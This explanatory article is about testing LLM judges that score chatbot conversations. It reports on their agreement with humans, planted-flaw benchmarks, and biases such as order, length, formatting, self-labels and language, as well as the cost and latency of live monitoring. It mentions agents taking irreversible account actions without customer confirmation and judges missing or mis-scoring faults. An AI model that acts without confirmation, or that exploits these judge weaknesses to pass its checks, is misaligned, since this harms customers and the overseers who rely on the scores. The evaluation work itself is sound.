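| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 68.9% |
| People with each other | 0.65 | 74.8% |

The best two judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Their lead of 0.03 means little with only 37 conversations. GPT-4.1 gave identical scores almost exactly as often as people did but had a lower kappa, so both columns are useful.

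Negi and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini for the rest of the study because it was cheaper than GPT-5. GPT-5-mini also labeled failures in individual turns, such as forgetting a driver's request to avoid highways. The comparison with human ratings covered only the scores for whole conversations, so the kappa of 0.68 is not evidence that the turn labels are right. The finding that adversarial tests uncovered almost three times as many kinds of failure per conversation depends on those unchecked labels.

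In validating ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues report their judges' kappas, 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for dialogue quality, but give no figure for agreement among people. The 0.53 could therefore come from a weak judge or from questions on which people would also disagree.

### Comparing the judge with a simple rule

A judge should at least do better than a rule that ignores what anyone said, such as picking the longer transcript as the more successful conversation. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* made this comparison on 1,636 conversations between strangers, who talked for about half an hour and then answered a survey about how it went.

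The length rule was right 83.2% of the time on pairs that matched one of the best conversations with one of the worst, and the best judge reached 94.3%. On 1,000 pairs that were more ordinary, the rule was right 61.3% of the time, and no judge reached 70%. A judge that scored 65% on those pairs could therefore owe most of its accuracy to length rather than to any understanding of the conversations.

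The same researchers collected 200 calls in which someone booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Here the better rule was to pick the shorter call, which matched the majority of raters on who did the task better 65.0% of the time. The best judge matched the majority 64.7% of the time, and most other judges were close to 50%. An individual rater matched the other raters 84.2% of the time. The judges were fairly small models, with at most about 30 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

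The researchers also rescaled each judge's scores so that their average and spread matched those of people's scores on 32 reference conversations. On the flight calls, this reduced the average distance between judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. Rescaling makes scores from different judges easier to compare, but it doesn't change which of two conversations a judge ranks higher, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

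For the refund bot, a useful rule might flag every reply that contains a number of days. That rule would catch the false promise in the third reply but also flag the correct refusal in the sixth. The judge needs to be tested on whether it can distinguish the two.

### Planting a flaw in advance

A team can also test a judge by planting faults in conversations instead of asking people to find them. *RankJudge* builds a test from pairs of conversations based on the same reference document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single mistake in one turn. The judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are right, so picking the right conversation for the wrong reason doesn't count.

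The seven types of flaw are self-contradiction, evasion, poor organization, a fabricated answer, forgetting an instruction, failing to ask for clarification, and refusing unnecessarily. The good and bad conversations both give the assistant an opportunity to show the flaw. For a fabricated answer, for example, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant in the good one admits that it doesn't know. A judge therefore can't find the bad conversation just by looking for a difficult question.

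GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs and checked that each flaw appeared only where intended and that the document supported every other claim. Of these, 821 passed. The researchers then removed 118 pairs on which all judges gave the same verdict, 17 that people had found ambiguous or faulty, and 34 of the hardest, which were the most likely to have wrong labels. That left 652. The 17 came from a human check of only 120 pairs, so about 14% of those had a problem even after passing the automatic tests.

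*RankJudge* reports Elo ratings rather than accuracy. Each pair acts as an opponent with a difficulty rating of its own, and a judge with rating J gets a pair with rating P right with an estimated probability of:

1 / (1 + 10^((P − J) / 400))

The 21 judges' ratings ranged from 762 to 1959. The next table converts some of these ratings into success rates on two typical pairs: a hard one (rated 1525), where the assistant should have asked for clarification, and an easy one (rated 849), where it invented an answer.

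| Judge | Elo rating | Hard pair | Easy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | Over 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1713 | 75% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 2% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The gap between judges is much larger on the hard pair, because when a question is missing, there is no false statement to find. Weaker judges also tended to label many kinds of flaws as evasion, and the weakest overused that label by about 42 percentage points.

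These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the ranking is less useful now than the method. The ranking also depends on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, a case of judges favoring their own model's output.

The researchers tried to improve Opus 4.7's results with four new prompts, using changes such as more detailed decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None made it as good as the older Opus 4.6 with the standard prompt. If a judge fails validation and a clearer rubric doesn't help, trying another model may be a better use of time than further rewriting.

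A live judge usually scores one conversation at a time, which is a different skill from choosing between two. On 100 pairs, the researchers also had judges rate each conversation separately from 1 to 10. These ratings ranked the judges much as the pairwise choices did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. On average, the best judge scored the flawed conversations over 4 points lower, while the weakest three scored them less than 1 point lower. A gap that small would make it hard to choose a score below which to raise an alert.

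The refund team could test the judge by changing "30 days" to "60 days" in one reply of an old chat and cutting off everything after that reply. It would know the right verdict without paying anyone to label the chat, and could make as many examples as it liked of a fault that is rare in real traffic. Planted faults can't replace human ratings, though, because they cover only the mistakes the team has thought of, and a real conversation may contain several at once.

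### What agreement can hide

Human raters and the judge can agree because they make the same mistake. If they all work from an outdated policy page that allows 60 days, they will all pass the refund bot's third reply, and kappa will go up.

Gholami and colleagues describe a real case in which a judge rejected a correct answer. A user with a meeting at 11:00 Central Time on September 30 asked what time that was on the Pacific coast. The time-zone tool ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00. The assistant correctly answered 9:00, but the judge failed it for contradicting the tool. A human rater who checked the answer against the same tool output would probably have failed it too. To catch such errors, a team needs some items that an expert has checked against an outside source.

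Agreement between two model judges is even weaker evidence. *MemUse* reports a kappa of 0.89 between its first judge and a second language model on 56 items, but no higher than 0.43 between the first judge and either human rater. The two models may have learned similar habits from similar training, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with them.

Two raters can pass the same share of items and still disagree about many of them. In *MemUse*, the judge and the second annotator each passed 29 of the 56 items (51.8%), but their kappa of 0.21 implies that they gave opposite verdicts on about 22. Such a judge might still be good enough to estimate how often a chatbot succeeds, but it would be unreliable for identifying which conversations need attention.

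Singh and colleagues compared only average human and model scores in their study of voice agents for retail and telecom customers, which they note gives an upper bound on agreement. Even so, the safety scores for telecom calls were far apart. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as a plan change, that the agent took only after the customer confirmed. The human score was 0.99, compared with 0.20 from GPT-4.1 and 0.19 from GPT-5. For the share of necessary confirmations that the agent requested, the scores were 0.86, 0.19 and 0.20, respectively. The human scores come from one annotator, but the other two annotators also gave high scores.

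Singh and colleagues conclude that the judges recorded far fewer safety events than people did, and describe people as stricter on safety. But by the paper's definitions, a low score means that the agent acted without confirmation or failed to ask for it, so the judges were harsher on the agent, perhaps because they didn't count confirmations that people did. The researchers suggest that the rubric was unclear about calls in which the agent handed a risky request to a human, which the judges sometimes treated as a safe decision and sometimes as a failure to finish the job. A team that mistook the low scores for leniency and made its judge stricter would make the problem worse. Comparing the judges' verdicts with people's on each call would show which confirmations the judges didn't count.

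## Biases in judge scores and how to reduce them

Random errors in a judge's scores largely cancel out over many replies, but a bias pushes the scores the same way each time. Scoring more replies then only makes a team more confident in a wrong number. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases: judges favored answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from their own model. Later studies suggest that position bias is now small in some judges but not in others, that length bias varies from judge to judge, and that faulty measurement may explain much of the bias toward a judge's own model.

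| Bias | When it can arise |
|---|---|
| Order of the candidates | Only when the judge compares two replies or conversations |
| Length, formatting and tone | In any score, including a live score for one reply |
| Preference for the judge's own model, or for a label | In any score |
| Weaker judging in some languages | In any score |
| Influence of earlier verdicts | When the judge can see those verdicts |
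| Missed faults in the middle | When the prefix or transcript is long |

A live judge that scores one reply at a time can't be biased by the order of candidates, but the order in which its rubric lists the possible scores could still affect its ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each position. A five-point scale takes ten versions of the prompt, which would be too many to run on every reply in live use, but a team can try a reversed scale on a sample of old replies.

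### Order of the candidates

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far from 50% of the time the answer shown first won. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was off by 8.3.

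*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five judges. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored at most 0.04 in that study but 0.125 in the one by Norman and colleagues. The actual gap is wider because Soumik subtracts the second position's share of wins from the first's, and on that scale 0.125 would be 0.25 if there were no ties. The results probably differ because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, which they could easily call a tie, while Norman and colleagues used real pairs.

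A judge can favor the second position rather than the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of order bias, and in 794 of them it chose the summary in the second position in both orders.

### Judging 200 pairs in both orders

Suppose the old and new versions of the refund team's bot reply to the same 200 customer messages. The judge compares each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and must pick a winner each time.

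| New bot shown first | New bot shown second | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New bot wins | New bot wins | 90 |
| Old bot wins | Old bot wins | 50 |
| New bot wins | Old bot wins | 48 |
| Old bot wins | New bot wins | 12 |

The verdict reversed on 60 of the 200 pairs (48 + 12), or 30%. The new bot would have won 138 pairs (69%) if the team had always shown it first, but 102 (51%) if the team had always shown it second.

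Treating each reversal as a tie, worth half a win, gives:

(90 + 60 / 2) / 200 = 60%

This is also the average of 69% and 51%. The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 66%, so the new bot still looks better, but by less than the first run suggested. Leaving out the reversed pairs would give 90 / 140 = 64%, which fairly describes only the pairs with a stable verdict.

The first position won 236 of the 400 verdicts, or 59%, so the order bias is 9 points on Norman and colleagues' measure. If the 60 reversals had split evenly between the two positions, that measure would be zero and either order alone would have given a 60% win rate, but the judge would still have reversed its verdict on 30% of pairs. A team should therefore report the bias, which measures how much a single order can distort a win rate, along with the reversal rate, which measures how often a single verdict depends on the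 order.

A reversal rate of 30% is realistic. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% to 53% for four judges that had to pick a winner. If the judge may declare a tie, some pairs will get a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The paper counts these separately from strict reversals, while Soumik records both as ties.

Ties are less useful when the team needs a decision on every pair. Soumik also tested the judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Judging in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because every pair has a right answer and a tie counts as wrong. Part of the original 73% was luck, since the verdicts that reversed were correct only when the answers came in a favorable order. Soumik nevertheless concludes that swapping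 throws away correct verdicts. If the team is choosing which of two drafts to send a customer, it can pass the pairs with reversed verdicts to another judge or a person.

### Length

Soumik's five judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The tests ran from April to June 2025, so all five are now old models.

To measure length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and an expanded version that added no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the longer answer always wins.

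The table shows this score for a plain prompt, then each judge's agreement with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench under four methods. "Step by step" means the judge had to write an analysis before its verdict. "Combined" adds a rubric with five criteria and runs the whole prompt in both orders.

| Judge | Length score | Plain prompt | Both orders | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
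| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |

Three judges favored longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favored shorter ones. Soumik attributes this to Claude and GPT-4o penalizing filler, while the other three reward length itself. To test whether the judges could recognize useful length, another 25 pairs each compared a thorough answer with a version cut to about 40% of its size. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude doesn't simply favor short answers.

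The evidence that this is a lasting difference between the models is weak. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, and it rose to +0.14 with the combined method. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Soumik suggests that longer answers may look more thorough when the prompt asks for a detailed analysis.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01, and for Llama 3.3-70B it was 0.001. But their pairs also differed in quality, so a judge could reward padding in some pairs and still show almost no correlation if it chose short, better answers in others. Soumik's test keeps the facts the same, so it better shows whether filler can sway a judge.

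### Which remedies worked

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The rubric alone changed agreement by about two points at most for any judge.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain came from calling more ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. Claude's gain must have another source, because its share of ties fell from 24% with the plain prompt to 12% with the combined method.

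Better agreement with people didn't remove the length bias. With the combined method, all five judges favored longer answers, and Llama's length score rose to +0.56. No method Soumik tested reduced this bias in all five judges.

On LLMBar, the step-by-step prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and lowered no judge's accuracy, whereas the combined method lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik therefore recommends the step-by-step prompt as a default for untested judges. But in Subasic and colleagues' study, a yes-or-no judge agreed less with people when it was asked for an explanation, so the step-by-step prompt still needs testing on the team's own replies.

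A team can measure a live judge's length bias by adding a sentence that repeats something already in the reply. The verdict on the refund bot's return deadline should stay the same. If it changes, a narrower question may help, because length is less relevant to "Does this deadline match the policy?" than to "How helpful is this reply?"

### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting affected most of Soumik's judges more than length did. The judges compared answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which formats text with headings, bullets and bold type. On a scale like the one for length, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

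Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so the 57% figure is a rough guide to what readers want.

The step-by-step prompt lowered the preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more direct remedy is to convert every reply to plain text before the judge reads it, unless the team also wants to score the formatting. Soumik also suggests telling the judge to disregard formatting. That is easier, but such instructions can fail. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, a similar warning didn't stop earlier scores from influencing the judge.

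There is less evidence about confident tone. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) provides the closest result. It tested 26 judges on answers to questions about images. One test removed both the question and the image, leaving the judges no basis for a high score. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the largest possible drop, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on by 92%, and GPT-5.1 by only 20%, so GPT-5.1 still gave good marks to answers it couldn't check. The experiment didn't vary how confident the answers sounded, so it shows only that some judges can give a plausible answer a high score without any evidence.

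The refund team could test tone directly with four versions of the third reply:

| | Confident | Tentative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "We accept returns for 30 days." | "I think we accept returns for 30 days." |
| False | "We accept returns for 60 days." | "I think we accept returns for 60 days." |

A judge of correctness should pass both replies in the first row and fail both in the second. If it fails the tentative false reply but passes the confident one, tone is affecting the verdict. The test works only for judges of correctness, because a judge of overall quality might reasonably score a bot higher for admitting uncertainty.

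### The judge's own model and the author's label

*RankJudge* found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked higher as judges when they had written the test conversations. But the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so the result can't show that a judge prefers its own writing to another model's. Models may just be better at finding flaws they planted themselves. Either way, a team shouldn't use the same model to write the test cases and to judge them.

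Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from accurate judgment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten models the same list of 200 story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model select 20 for a story, 30 times over. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them. The models wrote no stories, so a judge couldn't recognize its own writing style.

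Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

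This suggests that simple comparisons exaggerate self-preference. Some judges may still favor their own replies, because the judges varied a lot around the average. Real chat replies also contain the stylistic cues that the experiment removed.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed each judge selections labeled as its own or another language model's. Half of the labels were false. They used pairs that the judge had rated about equally when the source was hidden.

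| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling work as the judge's own or another model's moved the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under "other".

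The researchers repeated the labeling test with research proposals rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

For live scoring, the judge's prompt should give the text a neutral name, such as "reply to check", and leave out the name of the model that wrote it. This matters most when the same model writes and judges the replies. A program could also accidentally imply that the judge wrote the bot's replies by passing them in as the judge's own earlier messages. Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels, so the size of that effect is unknown, but putting the conversation into the prompt as quoted text easily avoids it.

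### Weaker judging in some languages

A judge that works well in English may do worse in another language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested this without human raters. A program damaged good answers by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or adding repeated sentences. The judge then had to choose between the original and the damaged version, shown in both orders.

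KC tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 such pairs in each of four languages.

| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% |

In Swahili, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on fewer than half the pairs, but the original's win rate differed by only eight points between the two orders. As in the 200-pair example, the net order bias was small even though many verdicts reversed. The last column covers only the pairs with repeated sentences, which produced 40 verdicts per language, so the judge chose the padded reply 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi.

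KC combines these measures into a reliability score:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × order bias) × length penalty

The length penalty applies only if the judge picks the padded answer more than half the time. This judge doesn't, so the penalty multiplier is 1. For Swahili, the calculation is (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.55. Hindi scores 0.71, and English and Arabic both score 0.70. KC recommends at least 0.65 for a judge in production, which rules out this judge for Swahili.

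KC chose the 0.65 threshold and the weights in the formula. The 16-point gap between Hindi and Swahili is slightly smaller than the 17.5-point gap in plain accuracy, so the combined score adds little to that comparison. The test used only ten original answers per language, and some may have been harder to judge than others. The program removes names partly by looking for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, so the damage may have been more obvious in some languages than in others.

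These numbers shouldn't be applied to larger, newer judges, but the method is useful for testing them. The refund team could take correct replies in each language its customers use and change the return deadline to a wrong one. If the judge catches far fewer of these errors in one language, the team could send replies in that language to a stronger judge or to people. An average across all languages would hide the problem, especially if most customers write in English.

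### Using judges from different companies

A panel of judges can reduce a bias that only one of them has. If three judges each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Three copies of one model are likely to help less than three models from different companies, though even those can share a bias. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favored markdown, and those four came from three companies.

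The evidence on panels is mixed. Soumik cites one study in which a diverse panel was more reliable and another in which adding judges amplified some biases. A panel can still keep a team from depending too much on one model. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that systems can rank in a different order when another company's model judges them.

A team can also correct for biases when it combines the verdicts. *OSCAR* (2026) estimates how much each judge's verdicts depend on the quality of the answers and how much on their position, their length and whether they come from the judge's own model family. Without the adjustment for position, Mixtral-8x7B appeared to be the second-worst of 20 judges at telling strong answers from weak ones. It ranked higher with the adjustment, so some of its apparent weakness was position bias. This kind of correction needs many comparisons and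 is better suited to ranking chatbots than to fixing a single verdict during a conversation.

### Earlier verdicts and earlier replies

In Temkit's experiments, a judge's earlier verdicts had a small effect on its next one on average, but some changes were much larger. In 15.3% of the test conditions, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave in a fresh chat. The figure was 29% for judging whether code was ready to use and 6% for judging whether a meal was healthy. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where the model had been uncertain as on items where it had always given the same answer. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because answers on borderline items can vary between runs anyway.

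Mixing items with different expected verdicts is a weaker remedy than starting a fresh chat, because even a balanced history of "yes" and "no" verdicts affected the results. Saved labels can also bias judges. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test on industry data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made and turned 10% of correct verdicts into wrong ones.

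Fresh calls solve this problem, but a live judge still reads the bot's earlier replies. There seems to be no published test of whether a bad reply in a chat lowers the judge's score for the next one, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues feared. The closest evidence comes from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), in which judges read a chain of reasoning before assessing its final answer. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the researchers inserted extra material at the end, and 18.4% when they inserted it at the start. Early text can therefore affect the verdict on what follows, although earlier chat replies, unlike a chain of reasoning, aren't meant to support what comes after them.

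The refund team could run its own test by pairing the same third reply with two versions of the second turn, one polite and one rude, that don't change the facts needed to judge the deadline. If the judge's verdicts on 100 such pairs differ more than when it scores the same prompt twice, the earlier reply is influencing the verdicts.

### Faults in the middle of a long transcript

A judge that reads a whole transcript may overlook a fault in the middle. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models checking financial documents were best at finding errors near the end and worst at finding those in the middle. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more errors toward the end of a chain of reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3.1 caught about the same share throughout. Neither experiment used chats, so it's unclear how often a judge would miss a false promise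 halfway through a support conversation.

Some judges handle long inputs better than others. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 was about 81% accurate at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). A small judge, Kev-4B, fell from 78% to 44%, though the 44% comes from only nine items. The test compared two replies after a long context and didn't vary where a fault appeared, so GPT-5.6 could still be worse at catching faults in the middle of a long input.

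Comparing a judge with people may not reveal the problem either. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a series. If human raters and the judge both overlook the middle of a chat, their scores will still agree. Planting errors avoids this because the team already knows where they are. The team could put the false 60-day deadline in the 2nd, 10th or 19th reply of the same 20-turn chat and compare how often the judge catches it at each position.

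Scoring each reply separately would make the judge look at the middle of the chat, but it can miss faults that depend on several turns. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that scored a live ordering agent's turns one by one caught faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, but missed others that required comparing turns, such as a mistaken belief about what was in the customer's cart. A judge can check for both kinds of fault by writing a note on every reply before it rates the whole conversation, as in *CoReflect*. The planted deadlines would show whether those notes improve recall in the middle of the chat.

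## Where the judge runs, how long it takes and what it costs

A judge that catches the refund bot's false promise too late doesn't help the customer. The team can run the judge before the customer sees the reply, just after, or once the messages have stopped.

| When the judge runs | What it can still prevent | Delay for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply appears | The customer reading the false promise | The judge's full running time |
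| Just after the reply appears | The customer packing the parcel, if a correction comes in time | None |
| After the conversation goes quiet | The same mistake with later customers | None |

Suppose the bot takes three seconds to write the third reply and the judge takes two seconds to check it. If the bot normally shows its words as it writes them, the customer can start reading almost at once. If the judge has to check the reply first, the customer waits five seconds to see any of it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarizes older research, which found that people keep their flow of thought through a delay of about one second, may lose it at four, and stop paying attention at around ten.

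A system can shorten the wait by checking the reply in pieces. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to do this with Amazon's cloud content filters. In the default mode, the filter scans each piece before the customer sees it. In the other mode, the customer gets each piece without delay, and the filter blocks the rest of the reply once it finds a problem. The customer may already have read the bad part by then.

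Small pieces can also separate a claim from the words that make it false. The default piece in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters. The refund bot's third reply, "Yes, you can still return it. We accept returns for 60 days", would break just before the number. A judge given only the first piece would have no deadline to compare with the policy, though it could already reject the first sentence if it had the purchase date.

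### Voice leaves almost no time

In ordinary conversation, people leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers, according to *Human turn-taking development*. Voice bots are slower, and *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of less than about a second before the caller hears anything. Detecting the end of the caller's speech and transcribing it takes 150 to 300 milliseconds, the language model gets about 500 to start its answer, and producing the first sound takes another 100 to 200. That leaves at most about 250 milliseconds for a judge.

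Even small language models are too slow for that. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) lists four that need 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to begin answering a 10,000-token prompt with reasoning turned off. Reasoning can add several seconds.

A voice bot can instead start speaking while the check runs. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes checks that run on the transcript of the bot's answer, by default after every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. Text usually arrives faster than the bot speaks it, so a check can often cut off a bad answer before the caller hears it.

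At 150 words a minute, the voice would reach "60" in the third reply after four seconds. If the full text were ready when the voice started, a judge that took three seconds could stop the speech before the caller heard the false deadline. But the caller would already have heard "Yes, you can still return it", so the bot would have to correct itself.

OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a design for replies that must be checked before the caller hears them. The design keeps transcription, the text agent and speech generation separate, and generates speech only after the system has approved the answer. The caller therefore has to wait for the whole check to finish.

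### What monitoring tools do

LangSmith and Grafana are mainly for the second and third placements. They score traffic the bot has already logged, so their ordinary judges don't hold back a reply. Grafana's default time limit for one judge attempt is two minutes, which is too long for a customer to wait.

LangSmith runs a conversation judge once per completed thread, and other judges on individual traces. A team can chain judges, for example by running a second one only when the first gives a correctness score below 0.5. When a thread becomes inactive, the conversation judge receives only the past seven days of it, so it would miss the first week of a two-week support case.

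Grafana's *Configure evaluators and evaluation rules* describes how to run a judge after each reply the user sees or after the conversation has been idle for a set time. With the "Sequential gate" setting, the judge scores only replies that pass a fixed check. For the refund bot, checking for a number of days would cut judge calls from six to two, but the judge would not score a reply that said only "Yes, you can still return it".

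Grafana also limits the transcript to 32,000 bytes, or roughly 26 English turns of 300 tokens each. It shortens longer transcripts by cutting the middle of long messages, starting with the bot's earlier ones, and marks each cut. A false promise in the middle of a long early reply could be cut before the judge reads the transcript.

A busy conversation may also never go quiet long enough to trigger an idle window. OpenObserve, another monitoring tool, therefore scores a session after two minutes of inactivity or when the session is four hours old, whichever comes first.

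### The cost of rereading

A live judge that reads the whole prefix has to reread the early turns every time. If a conversation has T turns of L tokens each, the judge reads L tokens at the first turn, 2L at the second, and so on:

L × (1 + 2 + … + T) = L × T(T + 1) / 2

A judge that rereads the conversation after every turn reads 63,000 tokens over 20 turns of 300 tokens each, compared with 6,000 for one reading at the end. The ratio is (T + 1) / 2 for a conversation of T turns, so live scoring costs 3.5 times as much for the six-turn refund conversation and 20.5 times as much for a 40-turn conversation.

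The judge's instructions and the return policy add to the difference. If they take up 1,000 tokens, judging the 20-turn conversation takes 83,000 tokens if done live and 7,000 if done afterwards. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, judging 10,000 such conversations a day would cost $830 live or $70 afterwards, not counting the text of the verdicts.

The next table compares ways to reduce the 63,000 tokens, leaving out the instructions and policy. It assumes reused text costs a tenth of the normal price.

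| What the judge reads | Tokens per 20-turn conversation | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The full prefix at every turn | 63,000 | Nothing |
| The full prefix at every turn, with caching | Equivalent to 11,700 | Freedom to rearrange the prompt |
| The current turn and the three before it | 22,200 | Anything said earlier |
| The full prefix at every fifth turn | 15,000 | Up to four turns of warning |
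| The full prefix at every turn, in 10% of conversations | 6,300 on average | Any warning in the other 90% |
| The transcript once, at the end | 6,000 | Any warning during the conversation |

With caching, the model's provider stores its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt starts the same way. Of the 63,000 tokens, 6,000 are new and 57,000 are repeats billed at a tenth of the normal price, so the total cost is equivalent to 6,000 + 5,700 = 11,700 new tokens. The judge still reads everything. To benefit fully, the refund team would have to move the instructions that now follow the reply to the top of the prompt, because the provider can't reuse anything that comes after new text. Providers keep the stored work for only a limited time, so the cost may rise again if a customer takes a long break.

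A shorter window makes caching less effective, because the start of the conversation text changes whenever the oldest turn drops out. Under the assumed discount, the full prefix with caching costs about half as much as a four-turn window without it. Shortening the window to save money could therefore raise the cost and make the judge worse.

Caching can save time too. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested a robot controlled by Claude Haiku 4.5. With caching, the robot's median response time was 4.9 seconds. In an earlier run without caching, response times rose from 17.6 seconds in early turns to 85 seconds in late ones. These times include tool calls and waits caused by the provider's usage limits, so a judge that makes one call per turn would probably save less.

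Sampling suits a team that wants to know how often the bot fails. HoneyHive, which also makes monitoring software, suggests that teams with more than 10,000 events a day score 5% to 25% of their traffic and run cheap code checks on all of it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 daily conversations are bad. A perfect judge that reads a random 1,000 would find about 20 of them, and the team could estimate the failure rate as 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. But the judge wouldn't read the other 180 or so bad conversations, so the team wouldn't know to help those customers.

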